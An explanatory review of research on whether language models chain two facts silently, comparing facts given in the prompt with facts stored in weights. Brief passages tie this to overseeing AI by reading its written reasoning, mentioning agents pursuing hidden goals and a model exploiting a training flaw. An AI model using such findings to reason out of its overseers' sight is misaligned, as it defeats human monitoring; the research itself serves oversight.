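# Composing two facts from the prompt and from the weights in language models

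## Two places to put a fact, and what comparing them can show

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one piece at a time. It can draw the facts it needs for an answer from the prompt, which is the text it receives with the question, or from its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model answers. Researchers call the first kind in-context facts and the second kind parametric facts. The difference is clearest on two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts together. Models that must answer without writing out any reasoning succeed far more often when both facts are in the prompt than when both are in the weights, and researchers have not settled why.

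People who hope to supervise an AI system by reading its written reasoning want to know how much reasoning it can do without writing. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, used two-hop questions as a test case and made up 693 triplets of two people and a city. In one triplet, Russ's spouse is Hay, and Hay was born in Showing. (The names are odd because the researchers wanted words that the model handles as single units.) The test question is "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", and answering it takes one hop from Russ to Hay and another from Hay to Showing. The question never mentions Hay. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, call this kind of unnamed link the bridge entity.

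The same question can reach a model in three ways.

| Where the facts are | What stands in the prompt | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| In the prompt | Russ's spouse is Hay. Hay was born in Showing. In which city was Russ's spouse born? | Showing |
| In the weights, no written reasoning | In which city was Russ's spouse born? | Showing |
| In the weights, with written reasoning | In which city was Russ's spouse born? | The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing. |

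The question comes with an instruction to give only the answer in the first two cases, and to reason step by step in the last. Reasoning that a model writes out before its answer is called chain of thought (CoT). When the model instead chains the facts inside the network, without writing out any intermediate step, this is called latent composition.

Where a fact is placed might matter because of how the model produces an answer. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass up through a stack of layers, 32 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 and 80 in the 70-billion one. Each layer adjusts every vector, and the vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. A forward pass is one trip through the whole stack, and it produces one new token. "Showing" is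 a single token, so a direct answer to the question about Russ has to come from one forward pass.

Each layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward part. Attention moves information between positions, so that the hidden state at the end of a question can pick up something from a word near the start. The feed-forward part works on each position by itself, and much of the research on factual recall points to it. Balesni and colleagues cite evidence that a fact is stored mostly in the feed-forward parts of a few neighbouring layers. This division between the two parts is only rough. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) traced where the answers to real two-hop questions formed, and found that the feed-forward parts contributed more but that attention also contributed in a fair share of cases.

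If both facts about Russ are in the prompt, the prompt already contains every name the model needs. Attention can reach both sentences at once, and "Hay" appears in each. Balesni and colleagues speculate that this makes the prompt case easier, because the model doesn't need to retrieve anything from its feed-forward layers.

Parametric facts require more work in the forward pass. Some layer has to turn "Russ's spouse" into a hidden state that represents Hay, and a later layer has to retrieve Showing from that state. If the weights that link Hay to Showing are at layer 10 and the network only arrives at Hay at layer 20, the pass has already passed them. Chain of thought avoids this problem. Once the model has written "Hay", the name is available to the next forward pass from the first layer, and only an ordinary one-hop lookup remains.

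Facts enter the weights in two stages of training. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on chosen examples, and experimenters usually use it to plant a fact like Russ's marriage. Balesni and colleagues wrote each question-and-answer pair in 30 wordings so that the model would learn the fact and not just one sentence.

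They used invented people because correct answers about real people are hard to interpret. A model that names Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" may have combined two facts, or it may have seen "Imagine" and Yoko Ono together many times in pretraining. Biran and colleagues, who worked with real facts, tried to screen out such cases by also asking truncated questions ("The spouse of Imagine is") and discarding every item that a model could still complete correctly. This catches some shortcuts, but an invented person like Russ avoids the problem because the model can't have learned anything about him in pretraining.

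### The compositionality gap

The usual measure of failure with parametric facts is the compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022 in tests of the GPT-3 models. It is a conditional probability:

gap = P(two-hop answer wrong | both single-hop answers right)

For Russ, the experimenter asks the model whom Russ is married to, where Hay was born, and where Russ's spouse was born. The experimenter counts only triplets for which the model answers the first two questions correctly. Suppose a model gets both single hops right for 600 triplets out of 1,000 and then misses the two-hop question for 240 of those 600. The gap is 40%. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines the gap in its text as a share of all examples, which would make it 24% here, but its plotted curve shows the gap as a share of examples with both single hops correct.

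On that curve, the gap fell from 72% to 39% as Llama 3 grew from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, but it did not improve between 70 and 405 billion. GPT-4o had a gap of 49%. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18%, but it could reason in up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so its lower figure is no evidence of better latent composition. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Two of the four tasks behind the averages also have little to do with facts about the world (one is to give the Spanish for a word's antonym, the other to add 100 to a number and double the result), so the percentages are at best a rough guide to performance on factual questions.

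A gap of 40% shows that a model can have both facts and still miss the question that needs both, but it doesn't show why. The question that checks the second hop contains the word "Hay", but the two-hop question doesn't. So a model can pass both checks and then fail to retrieve a fact inside the longer question. It may not retrieve Hay from "Russ's spouse", or may retrieve it too weakly to then retrieve Showing. It may also retrieve what it needs and fail to combine it. Both kinds of failure widen the gap by the same amount.

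Biran and colleagues studied failures of this sort by patching, which means copying a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see what the later layers do with it. They took the hidden state at the end of a phrase such as "the performer of Imagine", inserted it into a prompt that leads the model to describe whatever occupies a certain slot, and checked whether the description named John Lennon. Among two-hop questions that a model had missed despite getting both single hops right, the description named the bridge entity in 41 to 78% of cases, depending on the model. Both kinds of failure seem to occur, but the method can't cleanly separate them, because it also missed the bridge entity in 25 to 54% of the questions that the models answered correctly.

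Two papers give an example of each kind of failure. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the entities of later hops are harder to find in the hidden states when the answer is wrong, and takes this as a sign that the longer question activated the later fact too weakly. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks from scratch. They found that when the second fact had appeared in training only on its own, the lower layers formed the bridge entity but the upper layers failed to use it. Even in this case, the distinction between retrieving a fact and using it is not entirely sharp, because using Hay to get Showing is itself a retrieval when the fact is parametric.

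### What the prompt condition adds

The experimenter therefore takes a second measurement, giving the same model both facts in the prompt and asking the same two-hop question, still with no written reasoning allowed. If the prompt contained only Russ's two facts, the test would be trivial, because Showing would be the only city mentioned. Balesni and colleagues added the facts of ten other triplets as distractors and shuffled the order, so that picking a city at random would succeed about one time in eleven.

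The figures below are invented. Both models answer every single-hop question correctly.

| Invented model | Two-hop, facts in weights, with CoT | Two-hop, facts in weights, no CoT | Compositionality gap (no CoT) | Two-hop, facts in prompt, no CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 10% | 90% | 96% |
| B | 97% | 10% | 90% | 11% |

Models A and B have the same gap. But Model B does hardly better than chance even when the facts are in the prompt, so it may have a general difficulty with chaining facts silently. That can't explain Model A's 10%, because Model A chains two facts from the prompt without writing anything down nearly every time, on questions of the same form. Its 10% needs an explanation specific to facts in the weights.

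Some models combine facts reliably from the prompt but not from memory, while others fail even when the facts are in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models after checking that each could supply every single fact. They scored 100% from the prompt and 37 to 64% from memory. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, pretrained on a trillion tokens, with three birth years and three statements linking people born in the same year, all in the prompt. None reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. Evidently, a model has to acquire the ability to chain facts from the prompt as well. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) states that the failures seen with parametric facts do not extend to facts in the prompt, which is true of many models but not all.

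Model A's 96% accuracy with facts in the prompt does not show that A would compose facts from its weights if it retrieved them both. Ignoring lucky guesses, its accuracy from the weights is the product r × c, where r is the probability that the network retrieves both facts while answering the two-hop question, and c is the probability that it combines them correctly once it has them. The 10% fixes only the product. If c is 96%, as in the prompt, then r is about 10% and nearly all the failures come from retrieval. But r could also be 100% and c 10%, in which case all the failures come from combining the facts.

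The prompt measurement would distinguish between these only if the network combined facts equally well from either place, which the measurement doesn't guarantee. When the facts are in the prompt, the word Hay occurs twice, and attention can match the two occurrences. When they come from the weights, one lookup has to produce a hidden state for Hay that a second lookup can use. A network could do the first well and the second badly, and the two conditions may also differ in other ways.

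### An earlier use of the same control

Researchers have moved facts into the prompt to find out what a training failure consists of since at least 2023, when Berglund, Tong and colleagues did so with single facts in *The Reversal Curse*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented sentences such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty facts had the name first and thirty had the description first, each in 30 paraphrases. When a question followed the order of training, the largest GPT-3 supplied the right name 96.7% of the time and the right description 50.0% of the time. When the order was reversed, it scored 0.1% and 0.0%. For facts it had learned name first, it gave the correct name no higher a probability than a random name.

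To test whether GPT-3 could reverse a statement at all, Berglund and colleagues put the statement in the prompt, after three worked demonstrations, and asked for the reverse. GPT-3 in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, scored 100% in both directions, except that the smallest missed one question in thirty (96.67%) in one direction. The control was easy, since the answer appeared a few words earlier in the prompt, and they report it for GPT-3 itself, not for the fine-tuned copies. Still, it showed that the models could handle a reversed question.

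These numbers come from models long out of use, but the interpretation has held up. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), a controlled study with artificial relations, attributes the failure to the order of the training text rather than to difficulty with inverse relations. Models trained on both orders had nearly identical forward and reverse accuracy.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) extended the comparison from single facts to pairs. On reversals built from nonsense words, models still did better with the statements in the prompt than after fine-tuning on them, though by a smaller margin than with more plausible material. The study then tested syllogisms, where the model has to draw a conclusion about X and Z from "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z". Models fine-tuned on the premises scored somewhat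 above chance, perhaps because training on text that links X to Y and Y to Z makes Z more likely to follow X, even without any inference. That association gives the wrong answer for most forms of syllogism, and the models did much better with the premises in the prompt.

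## The same facts in the prompt and in the weights: the main experiments

Most of the measurements that an explanation of the gap must account for come from two studies. Balesni and colleagues taught models invented facts like Russ's marriage, and also tested models with the same kind of facts in the prompt instead. Detkov and colleagues used real facts that large models already knew, and lengthened the chains from two hops to six.

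### Invented facts learned in fine-tuning

Balesni and colleagues wanted to give the models a fair chance to learn silent chaining, so they divided their 693 triplets into two groups. For 450 triplets, the fine-tuning data contained the two single facts and the two-hop question, answered both directly and with the reasoning written out. For the other 243, the data contained only the single facts. A model that learned the general skill from the 450 could apply it to the 243, whose two-hop questions it had never seen. With 30 wordings of each fact and question, the data came to 68,580 question-and-answer pairs, of which 13,500 were direct answers to two-hop questions.

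The main experiments used four models from 2024: the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from Alibaba, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Each model was fine-tuned on a single pass through the data. Each test question came after 20 worked examples from the training data, which showed the form the answer should take. Llama and Qwen could produce only tokens that belonged to a valid answer. A direct answer also had to name the city without naming the spouse, because a model that writes the spouse's name, "Hay", before the city, "Showing", has written down its reasoning.

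All four models did well on the single-hop questions, and Llama got every one right. They also did well on the 243 unseen two-hop questions when they could write out their reasoning. GPT-4o did worse here than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which may be related to how OpenAI's fine-tuning service teaches new facts. Without written reasoning, all four were at chance. If each of the 243 triplets has its own city, a random guess is right about 0.4% of the time, and the revised paper reports 0% accuracy for the models.

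The single-hop scores are weaker evidence of knowledge than they look. The researchers tested single facts with the same questions they used in training, so a model could pass by reciting a memorized sentence. The scores with written reasoning are more convincing because the questions were new. To answer one about the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the model had to name the spouse, Hay, and then the birthplace, Showing, and it usually did.

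Accuracy also doesn't measure how close a model came to the right answer, so a model that ranked Showing second among 243 cities every time would still score 0%. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers therefore also measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. They compared it with the loss on shuffled answers, where a city from another triplet replaces Showing. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training. On average, the right city was no more probable than a city from another triplet, as with the names in the reversal experiments.

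This result is evidence against the network composing the two facts even weakly. If the lookup of Hay had worked weakly and led weakly to Showing, the probability of Showing should have risen at least slightly above that of the other cities.

The direct two-hop examples in the training data made no visible difference either. The researchers fine-tuned Llama again without the written-out reasoning, and once more without any two-hop questions. Llama still knew the single facts, but it got worse at answering with written reasoning, and its direct answers stayed at chance whichever data it had trained on. One possible reason is that memorizing the 450 answers was easier for the network than learning a method that works for any triplet, because each bridge entity appeared in only two single facts and at most one two-hop fact.

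### Facts that share a document or a prompt

A score of 0% could mean that Llama can't combine facts about a marriage and a birthplace under any conditions without writing out the intermediate step. Balesni and colleagues checked this with two easier versions of the test.

In one version, they fine-tuned Llama as before, except that each training document about a triplet contained both of its facts. The model learned to answer the request "Tell me about Russ" by saying that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in Showing. The marriage always came first, because a model that had read Showing before Russ would have had the reversal problem. The other version was the prompt test with ten distractor triplets, which involved no fine-tuning.

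Llama answered some two-hop questions correctly in both versions. The paper plots the accuracies but describes them in the text only as "non-zero". A non-zero accuracy with the shared documents is a real change from the 0% of the original experiment, but with the prompt it shows little, since guessing alone would score about 9%. The exact prompt scores in Detkov and colleagues are better evidence that models can chain facts from the prompt.

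The models may have succeeded with shared documents without composing the two facts. Balesni and colleagues themselves point out that a document in which Showing follows Russ trains the model to predict Showing after Russ. The model could then answer the two-hop question from that link alone, without using Hay. The fine-tuned models in the syllogism experiments may have relied on the same sort of association.

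Related facts are often separated in ordinary text, so the researchers also tried putting other material between the two sentences. Remarks about the couple (Russ is 1.75 metres tall and loves bouldering) hurt performance only a little, while facts about other triplets hurt it more. The documents with extra triplets listed all the marriages first and then the spouses' birthplaces. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance with three extra triplets, and fell to chance with ten, though the loss was still lower than on shuffled answers.

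The researchers take the better loss as a sign that Llama had learned some two-hop reasoning, but plain association could also produce it. A document with ten extra triplets mentions eleven cities. If Llama learned only that Russ goes with those eleven and divided its probability evenly among them, its loss would be ln 11, or about 2.4. An even division among 243 cities gives ln 243, or about 5.5. If the extra triplets varied from one document to the next, association would lower the loss further, because Showing would be the only city that appeared with Russ every time. The paper compares Showing with answers drawn from the whole test set, but it would be fairer to compare it with the other cities in the same documents.

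### How "The Two-Hop Curse" became "Lessons"

The fine-tuning experiment first appeared in November 2024 with a much stronger conclusion. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) reported that the models completely failed to compose separately learned facts without written reasoning, and took this as a sign that language models lack any general ability to do so. The subtitle, "LLMs trained on A→B, B→C fail to learn A→C", echoed that of *The Reversal Curse*, which all three had worked on.

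In addition to the experiments with invented triplets, the researchers tested nine leading models of the time on real two-hop questions from the dataset of Biran and colleagues, counting only questions for which a model knew both single facts. The models scored 0% in more than half of the question categories without written reasoning, but had at least some success in most categories with it. Two attempts to fix the failure in Llama, by controlling which layers stored which facts and by training it to represent the bridge entity, had also failed.

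The first version drew a cautiously hopeful conclusion for AI safety. If models can't reason well without writing out their steps, an AI agent might have to plan in text that people can read, which would make it less likely to pursue hidden goals.

But the results on real questions never fit well with a complete failure to compose facts, since a model that scored 0% in half of the categories still scored above 0% in the rest. Balesni and colleagues suggested that pretraining documents had mentioned the facts for those questions together, which may be right, but they did not test this.

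They later added a notice at the top of the paper saying that recent research had produced contradictory evidence and that a major revision was under way, and asking readers to wait for it before citing the work. The revision was published in 2025 as *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*. It added an experiment with a set-up similar to one that another group had proposed. Llama answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly without written reasoning when one fact was newly taught and the other came from pretraining. The newly taught facts were about invented people, so the model could not have memorized the answers. This result made it untenable to claim that models have a general inability to compose separately learned facts.

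The revision keeps the 0% result for two invented facts in separate documents but changes the conclusion. In the first version, the results with shared documents and prompts suggested that two-hop reasoning "is not a general ability" and works only for knowledge that people have already put side by side. In the revision, Balesni and colleagues conclude from the same results that models compose such knowledge more easily.

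They now warn that an experiment with invented facts can miss an ability that a model has, and that success on real questions can come from memorized answers. They also extended the test on real questions to 19 models, leaving out OpenAI's reasoning models because their written reasoning could not always be suppressed. Many of the 19 still scored zero in most categories when they had to answer directly.

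The revision also questions whether trivia is a good way to study the reasoning that worries people who oversee AI systems. A model looking for a way to exploit a flaw in its training may have most of the relevant facts in its prompt, and models chain facts most easily when they are in the prompt.

### Real facts in chains of up to six hops

Detkov and colleagues at the California Institute of Technology published ImplicitHop in October 2026. They took facts from Wikidata, a public database that links people, places and works by named relations. They chose 30 relations with a single value, such as director, father and birth year, and built chains by stepping at random from one well-known entity to another. "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" is a two-hop chain. They kept 200 chains of each length from one to six hops.

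They also tried to remove chains that a model could answer without composing facts. They dropped a chain if Wikidata directly linked two entities that were not neighbours in it, or if one entity's name appeared inside the name of an earlier one. For instance, a question about the University of Oxford already contains the answer "Oxford". These filters can't catch every such chain, because two entities with no link in Wikidata may still appear together in many pretraining documents. Some correct answers from memory may therefore come from association rather than composition.

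The memory test excluded any chain with even one fact the model did not know. In the prompt test, the facts were stated in the prompt and every entity had an invented name, so knowing about *Jaws* would not help. The prompt also included 16 decoy chains built from the same relations. A model that only looked for a birth year would therefore find 17, and a random choice among them would be right about 6% of the time. The models' reasoning mode was off throughout.

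The main results come from three large open models: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI's Kimi and Nvidia's Nemotron Ultra. With the facts in the prompt, all three scored 100% at two hops and at least 94% at three. When they had to recall the facts from memory, they scored 37–64% at two hops and at most 12% at four or more.

Accuracy also fell on longer chains when the facts were in the prompt. DeepSeek's scores were indistinguishable from chance by five hops and Nemotron's by six. Kimi held up longest and still got 29% right at six hops. These models can chain more facts from the prompt than from memory, but only a few in either case.

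In another condition, the prompt stated the facts under their real names, among 16 real decoy chains, so that a model could use the prompt and its memory together. The models scored 36 to 71% at six hops, compared with 4 to 29% with invented names in the prompt and 2 to 6% from memory. The best score with invented names and the best from memory add up to 35%, which is below the worst score with real names. The benefit is therefore larger than two separate chances at each question would give.

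Perhaps a model that loses track of the chain in the prompt can continue it using facts stored in its weights. Real names may also make guessing much easier. With 17 candidate answers in the prompt, a vague association between the first entity and a certain country or period might be enough to select the right one. Invented names rule out guessing from such associations, so they test chaining more cleanly.

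### The cost of each further hop

A simple hypothesis about these scores is that every join between two facts has the same chance of failing. The calculation that follows is not in the paper by Detkov and colleagues, though it uses their figures. A chain of k hops has k − 1 joins. If each join succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then

accuracy at k hops = s^(k−1)

A two-hop question has one join, so the two-hop score equals s. Two-hop scores from memory ranged from 37% to 64%. A model with s = 37% should score 5% at four hops and just under 1% at six, while a model with s = 64% should score 26% at four hops and 11% at six.

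The models scored at most 12% at four hops and between 2 and 6% at six. A constant loss per join is compatible with the weakest two-hop score, if a few lucky guesses account for the difference at six hops, but not with the strongest. If the loss were constant, any model that scored above about 49% at two hops should have scored above 12% at four, and none did. For the model that scored 64% at two hops, the third and fourth hops can have succeeded at most 43% of the time on average.

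The prompt scores are much further from what the hypothesis predicts. The table compares Kimi's scores with the prediction for s = 78%, the value that matches its score at six hops.

| Hops | Kimi, facts in the prompt | Constant loss per join (s = 78%) | Kimi's score as a share of its score with one hop fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 78% | |
| 3 | 99% | 61% | 99% |
| 4 | 81% | 48% | 82% |
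| 5 | 58% | 37% | 72% |
| 6 | 29% | 29% | 50% |

Fitting the success rate per join to the short chains instead works no better. A score of 99% at three hops implies that each join succeeds 99.5% of the time, which predicts about 98% at six hops, but Kimi scored 29%. Kimi's accuracy barely drops when the third hop is added but halves when the sixth is.

Chance variation can't explain this pattern, because with 200 chains the sampling error is only about 3 percentage points. Correcting for lucky guesses makes the last drop slightly steeper. A mixture of easy and hard chains would produce the opposite pattern, because the hard chains would fail early, leaving the easy ones, and each further hop would seem to reduce accuracy less.

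Kimi's scores look more like those of a network that can do about three hops in one forward pass before it runs out of layers. But prompts with more hops are also longer. With 17 chains in each, a two-hop prompt contains 34 facts and a six-hop prompt contains 102, so Kimi may be failing to pick out the right chain from the decoys. An experiment that kept the number of facts constant while lengthening the chain could distinguish the two explanations.

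Models may answer some two-hop questions correctly from memory because the entities appear together in pretraining text. Such associations are less likely to span four or six facts, which could be a separate reason that accuracy from memory drops so steeply.

### A two-hop task that also fails in the prompt

Large models can't always chain two facts they see in the prompt, despite their perfect two-hop scores there. Detkov and colleagues show this in a second test. The prompt describes a random network of 50 to 60 points with two-letter labels and lists the connections between them ("AB-CD, YE-LY"), with an average of three per point. The questions are about the points exactly one, two or three steps from a given start. The test doesn't depend on memory, since the labels are random and every connection is in the prompt.

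DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron named a direct neighbour of the start 99 to 100% of the time, but a point two steps away 9 to 40% of the time. Roughly eight points lie exactly two steps from a typical start, so a random guess would be right about 15% of the time, and the lowest two-step score is no better than that.

The results were similar for other questions about the same networks. The models counted direct neighbours correctly in 43 to 69% of cases, but counted points two steps away correctly in at most 16%. Asked whether a certain point lay exactly three steps away, they were right about half the time, as expected by chance. Twelve other open models, with 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, followed the same pattern.

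So the same models that never missed a two-hop question in one kind of prompt mostly failed in another. Several differences between the tasks might be responsible. Each relation in the Wikidata chains leads to one entity, while each step in the random network can lead to several, and the model has to exclude points that it could also have reached in one step. Connections in the network also run both ways, so a second step may lead back to the start. And the network has no named relations like "director" to indicate which connection to follow. The experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters most.

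In the comparison with memory, a prompt score therefore applies only to a particular kind of question. The two-hop Wikidata chains are a suitable control because the memory test uses the same kind of chain, and the models' perfect score shows that they can follow two named relations through a prompt. The random network would be a poor control because its low scores may have nothing to do with chaining two relations.

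### What each experiment holds fixed

Both studies compare facts in the prompt with facts in the weights, but each also changes something else between the two conditions.

| | Balesni and colleagues | Detkov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Invented in both conditions | Real in the memory test, invented in the main prompt test |
| How the facts entered the weights | Fine-tuning, with 30 wordings of each | Pretraining, with an unknown number of mentions |
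| Network | Fine-tuned copy for the weights, original for the prompt | The same network for both |
| Candidate answers shown in the prompt test | 11 | 17 |
| Two-hop score from the weights | 0% | 37–64% |

Balesni and colleagues keep the kind of fact constant but change the network. They compare a Llama that answered from the prompt without fine-tuning with a fine-tuned Llama that failed from the weights. Fine-tuning might have damaged the model's ability to answer such questions directly. They did not test the fine-tuned copy with both facts in the prompt. If it did well, damage from fine-tuning would be an unlikely explanation for the failure. The control in the reversal experiments had the same weakness.

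Detkov and colleagues avoid this problem because they don't modify the network. They replace real names with invented ones instead, but that can hardly explain why the prompt gives better results. Real names in the prompt made the task easier at six hops, so invented names probably made the prompt condition harder. The models still scored 100% at two hops.

Neither study removes the advantage of seeing the possible answers in the prompt. A model with eleven cities in its prompt only has to choose among them, while a model working from memory has to produce the name. Balesni and colleagues narrow this difference for Llama and Qwen by allowing only valid answers, but that list is still much longer than eleven. In ImplicitHop, a random choice among the 17 candidates would score 6%, so guessing alone can't raise a score from 64% to 100%. It is harder to say how much a list of candidates helps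 a model that has a partial idea of the answer.

Accuracy from memory also differs between the studies, at 0% in one and 37 to 64% in the other, ImplicitHop. The models in ImplicitHop are newer and mostly far larger. Its test facts concern well-known people and works, which pretraining text may have mentioned thousands of times, and some of the correct answers may be associations that the filters missed. Size and age can't fully explain the gap, because the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 went from 0% to about 20% when one of the two facts came from pretraining.

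## The view that models can compose but store new facts in an unusable form

Llama 3 scored better when one fact came from pretraining, which suggests that how a fact gets into the weights matters. On one view, this explains most of the gap between how well models compose facts from the prompt and from the weights. On this view, the network can chain two facts, but fine-tuning stores a new fact as a word to output, not as an entity that later layers can use for another lookup.

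This view would also explain why models compose facts in the prompt so much better than facts learned in fine-tuning. When the name "Hay" appears in the prompt, the network forms the same hidden state that it forms for this name in any other text. Fine-tuning may not have taught it to form that state from the words "Russ's spouse".

### An output that has to serve as an input

Balesni and colleagues suggested this explanation for the failures in their experiments. Training on Russ's marriage teaches the network to end its pass in a state that makes "Hay" the most probable next token. Training on Hay's birthplace teaches it to start from the token "Hay" and produce "Showing". To answer the two-hop question, the network must identify Hay and look up Hay's birthplace in one pass, but a state suited to producing the name may not work for looking up the birthplace.

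They offered this as speculation, but they had already tested a simpler explanation, that the two facts are stored in the wrong order across the layers. If facts landed in layers at random, the first fact would come before the second about half the time, so order alone should leave accuracy near 50% rather than 0%. They also forced the right order by training only layers 0–12 of Llama on the marriages and only layers 12–24 on the birthplaces. The loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance.

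Another experiment tried to make the bridge entity appear inside the network. During fine-tuning, Balesni and colleagues added a second loss on the hidden state h at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "Russ's spouse", at layer 10 of 32:

total loss = L_LM + c × L_aux

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting text, L_aux is the added loss, and c sets its weight. They tried two versions of L_aux:

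- Logit lens: L_aux = −log P(Hay | h). P is the probability that "Hay" would get if the network's final output step were applied to h directly, as if layer 10 were the last layer.
- Embedding lens: L_aux = −cos(h, E). E is the vector with which the token "Hay" enters the first layer, and cos measures how closely the directions of two vectors agree, with 1 for the same direction.

Neither version helped. The added loss reached its target on the training questions, but on the test questions the logit-lens loss was around 10 and the cosine around 0.2, both close to chance. The network had apparently learned which name to put there for the training couples, but not how to find it for others. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a network can use a bridge that is in place, because the bridge was never in place on the test questions. Balesni and colleagues also point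 out that neither loss rewards the later layers for using the bridge in a second lookup.

A model may represent a bridge entity in a form that researchers can detect but the model can't use for reasoning. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) tracked networks through training and found that their early representations of bridge entities were easy to decode but varied with context. The networks developed multi-hop reasoning later, when the representations of the same entity had converged across contexts.

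### Edited facts as bridges

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) presents the most detailed case for this view. It studies knowledge editing, in which experimenters change a fact that a model already holds. For example, after plain fine-tuning to teach it that the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya is a citizen of Latvia, Qwen2.5 answered "Latvia" when asked for the official language of her country of citizenship.

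Two benchmarks test whether a model can combine an edited fact with others it knows. MQuAKE, from 2023, pairs invented changes to real facts with questions of up to four hops that depend on them, and RippleEdits checks the consequences of an edit more broadly. Shi points out that such tests mix easy and hard questions. If the edit changes the last fact in the chain, the answer is the word that fine-tuning taught the model to produce. If it changes the first fact, that word names only the bridge entity, and the answer is something the model already knew about that entity.

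Of the 300 two-hop MQuAKE cases that Shi used for Qwen2.5, 241 had the newly taught word as their answer. Plain fine-tuning got 81 to 89% of such questions right, but this may not involve any composition, since the model had just been trained to give that word. Shi therefore concentrates on 213 questions in which the edited fact supplies the bridge. RippleEdits separates the two types of question, and on it the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 scored 76% when the new word was the answer but 30% when it was the bridge.

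### Where the second lookup gets its entity

If the stored form is the problem, researchers should be able to see what form the later layers need and what form fine-tuning produces instead. Shi used the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3.

To find out by which layer the second hop needs the bridge entity, Shi gave the unedited models questions containing a phrase such as "the country of citizenship of [person]". At the last token of the phrase, Shi patched in the same model's hidden state for the country's name in a neutral sentence ("This is about Japan"). Qwen2.5 answered 6% of these questions correctly without the patch, up to 20% with a patch at layers 2 to 10, and 34% when the country's name replaced the phrase. Patches in late layers had no effect, so the entity has to be present by about layer 10. The scores are low partly because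 Shi did not check whether the model knew the second fact.

The information at the bridge phrase also has to stay available over a range of layers. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5, Shi blocked all later positions from attending to the phrase from a chosen layer onward. On questions the model normally got right, it kept 86% of its correct answers when the block began at layer 22 and 99% when it began at layer 24. The later positions evidently draw on the phrase until about layer 24, and Shi calls this whole range the reading window.

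However, blocking attention to the bridge position from the early layers onwards removed only 40 to 48% of the correct answers. For the rest, the model may have used other words in the question, or an association between the person and the answer. Shi's account of the second hop can therefore apply to only some of the questions that models answer correctly.

Shi then measured what fine-tuning had left at the bridge phrase, using a relative squared distance:

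distance = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here h is the hidden state at the end of the phrase in the test question, e is the state that the original model forms for the new entity in the neutral sentence, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The distance is 0 if h and e are identical and 1 if h is a vector of zeros.

At layer 24 of Qwen2.5, the median distance to the new entity was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after fine-tuning. Learning that Lipnitskaya is Latvian had not moved the model's representation of "the country where she holds citizenship" closer to Latvia. The hidden state was nearer to the new country than to the old one in 23% of questions before the edit and 38% after it, although the models could state the new fact 97 to 100% of the time when asked directly.

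The wrong answers fit this account. The model answered with the bridge itself in 25 to 56% of the errors after fine-tuning, depending on the model and training method, as Qwen2.5 did with "Latvia". In other errors, it answered from the old fact. For example, after learning that gelato comes from Portugal, Qwen2.5 still gave Rome as the capital of gelato's country of origin.

### What happens when the bridge is repaired

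If the bridge is the only thing wrong, replacing it should restore the right answer. In models that had learned the edits, Shi replaced only the state at the bridge phrase, patching in the original model's state for the new entity. On Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on the 213 questions from 21–28% to 54–55%, regardless of which standard training method had taught the fact. Accuracy after patching was 35–45% on Llama 3 and 45–51% on Qwen3.

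Patching in the old entity, or an unrelated one, gave at most 20%, so the gain depends on which entity the patch supplies. Shi also ran the reverse test on models trained with a new method that does put the right entity at the bridge. Patching the old entity back in lowered their accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

These are good controls, and they show that the later layers can carry out the second lookup from a hidden state in the middle of a question. But the patch supplies the result of the first lookup by inserting a state that comes from reading the country's name. At the lowest layers, this is almost the same as writing the name into the question. The test therefore doesn't show whether a network can learn to produce the right state by itself.

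The patch also doesn't fully restore performance. The same replacement gave 68% in the unedited Qwen2.5, so fine-tuning must have damaged more than the bridge. Shi's conclusion that only the bridge is wrong is a little too strong.

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) also found a similar effect in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, after teaching models biomedical and academic facts that the models mostly had not known. Qwen2.5-7B recalled 99.6% of the biomedical facts but chained two of them only 12.4% of the time. The researchers then copied the model's own hidden state for the first entity from one layer to another within the same question, which raised accuracy to 50.4% with the best choice of layers. Copying a state from an unrelated fact gave 19.4%.

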